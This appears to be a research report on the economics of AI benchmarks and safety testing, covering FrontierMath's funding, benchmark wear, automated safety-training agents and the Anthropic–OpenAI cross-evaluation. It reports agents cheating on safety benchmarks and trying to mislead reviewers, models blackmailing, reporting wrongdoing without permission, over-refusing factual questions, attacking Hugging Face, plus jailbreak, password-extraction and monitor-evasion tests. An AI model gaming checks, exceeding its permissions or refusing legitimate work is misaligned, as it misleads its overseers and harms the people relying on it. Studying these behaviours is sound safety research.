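Some of the benefit still goes to rivals. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, a large data supplier, sells to Chinese developers, and that RL environments did much to improve recent models from two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer and sometimes advises it on building environments. It also seems to want many competing suppliers, because competition lowers prices. These practices could help rivals that later buy from the same suppliers. OpenAI is building its own team to create training data, and Barber and Denain list confidentiality among the reasons for doing such work in-house.

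These figures show that developers expect training tasks to pay, but they don't show that public benchmarks do. One employee of a start-up that sells environments estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. The figures also don't show how much profit the tasks bring. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI improved its main models for 18 months mostly through this kind of training, without changing the base model. But if every leading developer buys similar tasks to keep up, customers may get most of the benefit.

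### What OpenAI got from FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical advice.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see all the problem statements and all the solutions except those for a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

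Epoch AI could not publicly disclose OpenAI's role without permission. It asked before the benchmark's launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. That day OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its agreement would have let it tell them.

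OpenAI could therefore keep much of the benefit. It could test unreleased models privately and study the solutions to see where they went wrong, and no rival could do either with the same problems. It also had a striking result to announce at the launch of o3. Epoch AI did not say what OpenAI paid. At $20,000 per problem, a top price rarely paid for a training task, 300 problems would have cost $6 million, a tiny fraction of OpenAI's computing budget. A small improvement in OpenAI's models would have been enough to repay that.

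It is less clear whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to improve its models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Such an agreement would not by itself stop a developer from using scores to choose between versions of a model, or from buying similar problems to train on. Nothing in the public account shows that OpenAI did either, and the best-documented private return is publicity.

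That publicity depended on people trusting the score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's figure was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it tested the model on the held-out set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would own and see even the held-out problems. He wanted to see how the model did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. A developer that knows the problems but not the answers can't copy the answers into its training data, but it could hire mathematicians to solve the problems or train on similar ones.

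Other companies benefited from FrontierMath because Epoch AI also tests their models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% of the private problems in the main set and 19% of those in Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems. Google could use those results to judge and advertise its model without paying for the problems. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, which solved 2% of Tier 4, and Epoch AI kept the right to publish the result whatever it was. Customers and researchers can compare these scores for free.

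OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores are harder to compare because Epoch AI did not run OpenAI's tests of o3. Epoch AI notes that its own results may differ because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing or a different set of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of the problems, leaving 338 in all, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Every developer with a published score benefits from the corrections, including those that paid nothing towards the benchmark.

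### The case that every frontier benchmark is a public good

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang treat a frontier benchmark, whether it measures capability or safety, as a public good once people use it as a common standard. They use a formula to show why private companies would invest too little in it.

In their model, I is investment in a benchmark, B is its validity (how well its scores reflect a model's true quality), V(B) is the value of that validity to society, and C(I) is the cost. Society does best when it chooses I to maximise V(B) − C(I). A private producer keeps only a share α of the value, where α is between 0 and 1, so it maximises:

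αV(B) − C(I)

The producer captures only a share α of the social value it creates, so it stops investing when α times the social value of one more unit equals that unit's cost. Because α is below 1, it invests less than is best for society.

Suppose that a benchmark's validity equals the amount invested in it, I, that the social value of this validity is 20√I, and that each unit of investment costs 1. The socially best investment is I = 100, where the value of one more unit, 10/√I, equals its cost. A developer that keeps half the value invests only 25, where 5/√I = 1, and one that keeps a tenth invests 1.

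Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α, and list its value as a question for further research. Their model also leaves out the developer's gain from a better model. Suppose each unit of investment also earns the producer 0.5 from better products, reducing its net cost to 0.5. A producer that keeps half of the public value would then invest 100, but the best level of investment would also rise, to 400. Their argument is therefore strongest for an independent company that sells no AI model and earns nothing from hill-climbing. It is weakest for a developer's private training tasks, which are not a common standard and which the developer can withhold.

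A sponsor can also gain from a bad benchmark. Esposito and Zhang argue that when scores affect sales, reputation or regulation, companies gain from steering benchmarks towards what their own models do well. They can do this by influencing which tasks are included. The market may therefore produce too few good benchmarks and too many flattering ones. OpenAI sponsored and owns FrontierMath, on which it advertised a record score, but nobody has shown that it influenced the choice of problems in its own favour.

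Wage data from micro1, which recruits professionals and supplies their labour for AI training and evaluation, concern the cost of writing hard tasks. The data cover over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

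micro1 sells expert labour, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that such labour is scarce and valuable. The wages also reflect what the professionals chose to accept on one platform, and they cover training work as well as evaluation. They support the claim that hard tasks are expensive to write, but they don't show what share of a benchmark's value its sponsor keeps.

### How benchmarks wear out

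A benchmark loses value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic error (for example, from training on the benchmark's items), and ε is random noise. A benchmark with low validity B therefore gives noisier scores. An item adds most to B when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do, because items that every model solves or every model fails don't show which models are better. An item adds less if developers have trained on it or can predict it.

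Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and B is the number that separate the leading models. At first B is 100. If the models improve until they all solve the same 80 items, B falls to 20. If half of the remaining items then leak into training data, B falls to 10, and the random part of each score is ten times as large as it was at first.

Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, within 18 months of its release. Successors to several popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, have appeared in the past two years, and Kapoor and colleagues find that these newer tests are already approaching their limits.

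Sponsors must keep paying for new items, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise as models improve, since fewer people can write problems hard enough. Sponsors also have less time to recover their money. But a rival that waits to use the benchmark for free may gain less from doing so, because the benchmark may no longer distinguish the best models by then.

A benchmark's files are non-rival, but each developer that trains on the items makes the test less reliable for the others. In this respect a public benchmark is a common resource like an ocean fishery, open to anyone and depleted by heavy use. A developer that trains on the items gets a higher score and shares the damage with everyone else who relies on the benchmark. Training tasks also wear out, but by then a model has learned from them, which is their purpose.

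Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current test items secret while publishing how the benchmark's owners choose them and check for leaks. This would slow the benchmark's loss of usefulness, although a secret held-out set can distort scores in other ways.

### A simulated market with held-out benchmarks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford simulation of how the choice between public and held-out benchmarks might affect an AI market. The simulation has six developers, a benchmark producer, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's model has a level of skill in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each benchmark and each customer group weights these six skills differently.

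The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds, starting with four benchmarks and ending with 13. In each round, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, then see their scores and revise their beliefs about what each benchmark rewards. Customers and funders see the scores too. Language models make the decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders in one version of the simulation, and fixed rules make them in the other.

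Dave and colleagues compared five arrangements, from fully public benchmarks to fully held-out ones. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. A positive gap means the score overstates how well the model satisfies those customers.

When language models made the decisions, moving from public to held-out benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. The gap widened on the other three, which covered instruction-following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, in all ten runs. When fixed rules made the decisions, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

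The simulated held-out sets weight skills slightly differently from the public versions. For example, a model with 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning would score 0.605 on a clinical benchmark that gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. If the held-out version weighted the two skills equally, the same model would score 0.65 but be no more useful to doctors. In the simulation, developers tend to be strong in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole reward it, so a shift of weight towards reasoning makes their models look better than they are.

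Dave and colleagues also tested held-out sets with the same weights as the public versions. The consistent pattern disappeared, with each benchmark's gap widening in only 40 to 70% of runs. In the version with fixed rules, the change in weights alone explained 93 to 96% of the change in the gap. Secrecy had therefore affected how the benchmarks scored models much more than what developers built.

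The simulation suggests that a higher score may not lead the sponsor to a product that customers value more. Many of the relationships in it are assumptions, however. Dave and colleagues chose the skills, the benchmark weights and the customers' needs, and they did not model the private tests that real developers run. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

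### Safety tests as training signals

Safety evaluations can also serve as targets for iterative improvement and as training signals. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

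For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one AI chip and submitted it for scoring on three to five public safety benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried to improve on the best method so far.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

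(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40% to 85% on a benchmark would have closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, which prevented an agent from making a model look safe by making it less capable in the areas they checked.

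Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also beat the original model on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs $4 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the cost of training the models. The safety benchmarks already existed, so Anthropic did not have to pay to create them.

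Safety evaluations can also serve as training signals, which weakens the claim that capability benchmarks repay developers because only they can be used this way. The difference is how much the improvement is worth to the developer. Customers notice invented facts, so a developer can sell a model that invents fewer of them. It may earn less from reducing a rare tendency to seek power, even if it can train against that tendency just as easily.

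The experiment is less informative about dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a weapon. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests, but refusal doesn't show that the model has lost the ability. Where a dangerous ability is also useful, as with finding software flaws, the developer can use the test results to train a product that security companies will buy.

Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, so agents have nothing to train against. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which makes each trial slow and expensive.

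### What training does to a safety test

Once a developer trains a model towards a test, a better score may mean that the model is safer or only that it does better on that test. Suppose a model gives in to 40% of disguised harmful requests. After the developer trains it against the three kinds of disguise used in the test, it gives in to only 2% of requests that use them, but still gives in to 30% of requests that use other disguises. The model looks far safer on the test, but the rate for other disguises has fallen by only a quarter.

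Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping their tests separate. The agents could see their scores on the public benchmarks but not the test questions, and they never learned which benchmark was held out. A monitor rejected any method whose code used test data. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested models trained with the chosen methods using Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

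These precautions mattered because when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, and the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Even without cheating, the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

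In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to improve the Petri scores of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples. But Petri was now the training target, so the 65% is weaker evidence of safety than the earlier Petri results. Chen and colleagues reduced one risk by rejecting versions that had become better at recognising tests, but Petri was no longer an independent check.

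The improvements might also fade. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as the coding tasks that developers buy in large numbers.

A developer can partly guard against misleading benchmark scores by paying for a second test and never training on it. It has less private reason to fund this test than to fund the first, because the second test does not directly improve the model and customers may be content with the first score. Customers soon find out for themselves whether a coding model's high score was misleading, but they are much less likely to notice a rare and dangerous fault. A safety test kept out of training therefore matters more to the public than to the developer's sales.

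## Does one developer's safety testing serve the others, and do they rely on it?

A developer can run a rival's safety test on its own model, or use the rival's results to draw conclusions about its own model without running any tests. Free-riding can explain a large shortfall in safety testing only if one of these saves developers a lot of money. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that borrowing a test saves work but misses some problems, and that a rival's results help a developer decide what to test for but don't show whether its own model has the same problems.

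### Tests that developers give away

In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues later used to check their safety training. The user gives Petri a short description of a situation. An "auditor" model plays the people and computer systems in it, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

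According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic would probably have built something similar for its own use even if nobody else had wanted it, and publishing it cost little more, so the benefit to others was a by-product of the private return.

Anthropic names one outside user of Petri, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic reported at Petri's launch that the institute had tried an early version on Sonnet 4.5. The institute later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic names no rival developer among Petri's users, although any of them could run it without saying so.

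Anthropic has kept paying for improvements to Petri. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. The third version has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and software that surround it in real use. Rivals can copy the add-on, but each has to connect it to its own product.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation whose other tools include Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. Anthropic wants people across the industry to see Petri's results as neutral and credible. The move also benefits Anthropic, because a good score for Claude is more convincing when it comes from a test that the company doesn't control.

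Nobody seems to have published what it costs a developer to adapt Petri or Inspect to its own models. The closest evidence comes from two rival developers that once ran their own tests on each other's models.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their in-house safety tests on the other's models. They exchanged results and both published them on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

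Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already public, and both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests would measure the models' own behavior.

Anthropic mainly used an auditor model of the kind later released in Petri. The auditor worked from 250 scenarios, and scores were averaged over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. In one scenario, the auditor posed as a financial professional, and GPT-4.1 recommended risky, high-fee investments for a 68-year-old widow who had said volatile markets worried her. Claude Opus 4 judged the conversations, usually without information about which model it was scoring.

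OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would follow their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried several tricks to extract it. Other tests covered invented facts, scheming, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Each of the six models did something worrying in the simulations, but Bowman and colleagues did not think any was badly misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers did not intend. The table shows selected results from both companies.

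| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with clearly harmful requests | Opus 4 sometimes helped. Sonnet 4 was more cautious. | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped. o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4. |
| Encouraging a user's apparent delusions | Both did, Opus 4 more often | All four did, GPT-4.1 especially often |
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission | Both did occasionally, Opus 4 more than any other model | All four did occasionally |
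| Revealing the hidden password | Never | Never in o3's case |
| Answering hard factual questions | Refused up to 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more |

Neither company wanted people to treat these results as a ranking, because each had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic's software used a format for calling tools that suited Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations, often announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software did not support the connection that model needed. It also dropped tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and had to change its blackmail scenarios to use them on o3 and o4-mini.

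OpenAI found the exchange fairly straightforward but thought shared software and standards would make another one easier. Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, described the logistical investment as substantial.

The larger drawback of borrowing a test may be that it works less well on the borrower's model. OpenAI's testers found their attacks on operators' instructions by trying to break particular OpenAI models, then tried the same attacks on Claude. Claude did very well, as OpenAI expected, but it may have had weaknesses that attacks designed for a different model didn't expose. Anthropic had similarly built its blackmail scenarios around faults it knew Claude had. A developer that relied on a rival's tests would therefore tend to look for the rival's problems and miss some of its own.

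OpenAI and Anthropic both reported some benefit from testing each other's models. Most of what Anthropic found matched problems that OpenAI was already working on, though OpenAI also valued tests in areas it had not given priority, such as whistleblowing and strange spiritual talk in long conversations. Anthropic gained new evidence about Claude, and testing OpenAI's models helped it improve its tests. A developer can therefore gain by applying its tests to other companies' models, which gives it a private reason to share those tests.

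The two companies published their results after OpenAI had released GPT-5, which neither had tested in the exchange. The results also came too late to inform customers before they started using the six models.

Neither company appears to have announced a second exchange. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires staff to work with models they don't know well. They thought publishing tests would reach more people for less effort. Anthropic has published its blackmail scenarios and SHADE-Arena, which measures whether an agent can carry out a harmful task without a monitoring model noticing.

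Rivalry could also make it harder for developers to test each other's models, since each needs the other's permission to use them. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, after OpenAI allegedly broke its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

### Does a failure in one model predict a failure in another?

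Choi and colleagues assumed that developers' models tend to be safe or unsafe together because developers build them in similar ways. The exchange supports this for kinds of failure, since all six models sometimes encouraged delusions and occasionally reported wrongdoing without permission. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had an auditor test each model 50 times with no prepared scenarios. The main finding for every model was that it would give harmful help under certain pretexts, such as a role-play or a claim to be writing educational material.

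Six models from two companies are a small sample, and researchers choose tests they expect to find something. Still, a developer that reads about a failure in a rival's model has good reason to suspect the same failure in its own.

How often a model will fail is much harder to predict from a rival's results. In the altered blackmail scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of trials and o4-mini in 1%, although OpenAI had made both models at around the same time. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave far more help with harmful requests than o3 did. If one OpenAI model is such a poor guide to another, OpenAI can't learn much from a Claude result about how often its next model will fail.

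The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows a similar spread across more companies. It draws on public safety benchmarks that Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and others apply to many developers' models. Anthropic and OpenAI scored best, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral scored much worse. Developers can see these scores without paying for the benchmarks, but a company whose model did badly still has to find out why.

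A rival's result can therefore lead a developer to test more instead of less. In the earlier example based on Wagner's argument, a test costs $1 million, repairing a fault costs $30 million, and harm that people trace to the developer costs $100 million. If half of all undetected faults lead to such harm, each fault costs the developer $50 million on average if it goes undetected and $30 million if it is found and repaired. A test then pays for itself when the chance of a fault is above 5%.

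A developer that sees a 3% chance that its model has a particular fault won't test for it. If a rival then reports the fault in its own model and the developer raises its estimate to 30%, testing saves it 5 million dollars on average. A developer that put the chance at 10% would have tested, but a rival's clean result might lower its estimate to 2% and lead it to skip the test. It would then be free-riding on the rival's findings, which would be risky given how much models differ.

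If only 20% of faults led to harm traceable to the developer, repairing a fault would cost the developer more than the harm it would expect to pay for. Because the remaining harm would fall on others, testing would not be worthwhile for the developer even if a rival shared everything it knew.

### What nine developers test and publish

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine developers for the July 2026 edition of its index. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts gave grades from A to F. The table shows the grades most relevant to testing. Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities and the access it gives to outside testers. Information sharing covers what a company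 discloses about its models, risks and incidents, as well as its public policy positions.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D− | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | No |
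| Mistral | F | D− | No |

A safety framework explains how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, so the practice extends beyond the five companies in the table.

The three leaders test for several kinds of dangerous abilities. They try to find the full extent of what a model can do by giving it extra software and by testing versions that don't refuse requests. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of scheming and of models' ability to do AI research on their own. Google DeepMind reported its results in less detail. Meta had increased its testing but left out manipulation, and xAI published no data on AI research ability.

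None of the nine developers, including the leaders, ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without an AI model's help, for example in carrying out a dangerous procedure. Free-riding could explain this gap, because a good trial is expensive and its methods could help every developer. But there are other possible explanations. A trial takes time, which a developer racing its competitors would be reluctant to spend, and much of the benefit goes to possible victims.

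Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an evidence sheet from a previous edition, Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods but handed their data to the company, whose staff judged how severe the problems were and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers. In such cases, rivals and the public learn only what the developer decides to release.

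OpenAI also disclosed that its outside tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later came from agents that OpenAI was running internally.

### Free-riding, unequal stakes or neglect

The companies that test most also disclose most, but this only partly fits Olson's prediction that those with the largest stake contribute most to a shared good. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their AI models for their whole business, so a public backlash would hurt them badly. Meta and Alibaba are much larger, have other sources of income, and get lower grades. But Google also has plenty of other income, and tests about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

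The grades also don't show how much each company spends on safety testing, and nobody publishes comparable budgets. A small, organised team could earn a better grade than a larger one that disclosed little. The institute admits that it can't always tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would look much like one that didn't test.

If the smaller developers were free-riding, they would save money by running tests that others had designed, or would cite others' results as evidence that their own models were safe. A low grade isn't evidence that they do either. Free-riding also can't easily explain companies that do almost nothing, because a developer that doesn't run even a free test is passing up the benefit a free-rider would want.

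Neglect explains some of these companies' behavior better than free-riding does. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. A company that doesn't believe in a danger has no reason to free-ride on protection against it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud seem different, because the reviewers thought these companies relied on Chinese government rules instead of developing their own approach. Smaller developers may also think that their models are too weak to be dangerous, and some of them may be right.

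No study appears to have measured free-riding on safety tests directly. The index grades companies' practices, and the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI measured model behavior. Petri would be a good case for checking whether developers test less after a rival publishes a test, because its release date is known and anyone can use it, but developers would have to disclose what they spend on testing.

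### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have made their precautions depend on their rivals' conduct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out which protections its models need as they become more capable. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

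Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It had previously committed to keeping its models' risks at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In Version 3.0, it instead considers the risk from all developers together, and argues that the world could become less safe if one paused while others carried on without strong protections. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

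Anthropic's new policy separates what the company thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the unconditional commitments include its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, such as filters, limits on access and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic also promises that once its models become capable of serious sabotage, it will describe what they can do and how it monitors them. It has therefore committed to disclosing the kind of information that testing produces, whether or not its rivals do the same.

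Anthropic kept the passage about collective action almost unchanged in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) said in its notes on that version that it was still free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

The change may be smaller than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic giving a personal view, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to the post, many people had mistaken a statement of intent for a binding promise.

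OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. The Future of Life Institute reports a reviewer's judgement that it "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors", and OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. A reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had, in effect, dropped the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and that Meta had retreated too. These judgements apply to the documents as they stood in June 2026. OpenAI has since said it will rewrite its safety rules because of the Hugging Face attack.

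The reviewers warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, because each company can point to the least careful one. The institute is not neutral, since it favours firm commitments to pause. It also found that recent calls by Anthropic and OpenAI for the option to slow down were conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at once under rules that outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first.

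Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for dangerous help that people can get from any leading model. Suppose two developers have models that could help someone make a weapon, and each can add a filter that stops 90% of attempts. Anyone who fails with one model tries the other. If only one developer adds a filter, everyone still gets help. If both add filters that work independently, 81% of people fail with both models and 19% get help. Each developer's filter is therefore worth paying for only if its rival has one too.

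The argument is weaker when the harm comes from a developer's own model. OpenAI's agents would have attacked Hugging Face whether or not Anthropic had contained its own agents properly. A developer that relaxes its containment because a rival has done so adds a second source of danger without making itself any safer.

It is odd, then, that Anthropic's unconditional safeguards include those against chemical and biological weapons, for which a single filter is least useful in this example. The company may think no rival's model is yet as useful to a weapon-maker, which would make its own filter valuable. It may also expect to be sued or shut down if someone used Claude to make a weapon, even if another company's model would have given the same help, in which case reducing that risk would be a private return on the filter.

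These policies let a company do less when its rivals do less. That is more consistent with racing, or with a shared danger that depends on the least careful developer, than with free-riding on others' tests. Such conditions can also support cooperation, as in the repeated four-developer game, but only if they commit companies to act when others do instead of only excusing inaction.

### Why developers keep safety work private

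Developers also decide how much of their testing others can use. Bowman and colleagues write that companies like Anthropic do much of the work on alignment evaluations internally, and publish it after long delays or not at all. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists possible reasons for this, based partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies. Its author is confident that the companies withhold some safety work but much less sure why.

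Competition may be one reason developers don't share their safety methods. Business customers want reliable models, so a company that publishes its best methods gives up an advantage over rivals. It may also keep them private in the hope of complying with a future law before others can. The post cites a study of self-driving cars in which Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. This matches the case in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model where a rival's gain is the firm's loss. A developer in that position has a reason to run safety tests but also to keep them hidden.

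Some tests are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model gives useful advice on weapons may contain part of that advice, and publishing a jailbreak of a model on sale could help criminals until its developer fixes the flaw. Publication also makes safety tests less useful over time, as it does capability benchmarks. In these cases the public can be better off if the developer shares the work only with other developers or a government institute, although competition law may limit what rivals share.

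Safety work can also make a rival's product better. A method that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model more reliable, which customers will pay for. A developer could keep such a method private because it worries that sharing it would speed up AI progress, or because it wants to keep the improvement for itself. Outsiders would have trouble telling which reason it had.

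A company may also leave safety work unpublished because it would be embarrassing to reveal a danger it hasn't solved or a remedy it finds too expensive to use. Staff may have no time to write up small improvements. The post's author thinks such ordinary causes probably explain most unpublished safety work.

The evidence about individual companies is mostly anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had many people working on safety but didn't publish most of their work. One OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its research on the most serious risks, while a former colleague recalled pressure not to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but weighed the benefit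 against the time it took.

A delay matters because models change quickly. If a finding is useful to rivals for a year before newer models make it out of date, a six-month embargo removes half of its value to them. In the four-developer model, this is like reducing s, the fraction of each developer's work that is useful to each of the others, from 1 to 0.5. The table shows each developer's effective testing, which is its own work plus what it can use of its rivals' work.

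| Fraction useful to each rival (s) | Effective testing when each decides alone | Effective testing when the four decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When each developer decides alone, secrecy only adds duplicate work, as before. Secrecy causes a greater loss when developers cooperate. Four developers that shared everything and planned their spending together would each have 16 units of effective testing, but agreeing on how much to spend would achieve nothing if they kept everything secret.

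One developer can also keep its tests secret while the others publish theirs. Suppose three developers publish all their tests and together do 1 unit of testing. A fourth that publishes nothing can use their work, has no reason to do any testing of its own, and is as well protected as they are. It would still need the skill that Cohen and Levinthal describe, and the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that using another company's tests well is not easy even for a leading developer.

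## Which arrangements would raise spending on safety testing?

In the four-developer model, developers who act alone spend a total of 1 unit on safety testing. Acting together, they would spend 16, while 64 would be best for developers and outsiders combined. An arrangement for rivals to share the cost of tests they all use can raise spending from 1 towards 16. Raising it from 16 to 64 requires either a rule that makes developers count harm to outsiders or someone who pays on the outsiders' behalf.

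### Pooling money among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's main body for sharing safety costs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also lists Amazon and Meta as members. The forum's AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models and develop standardised evaluations.

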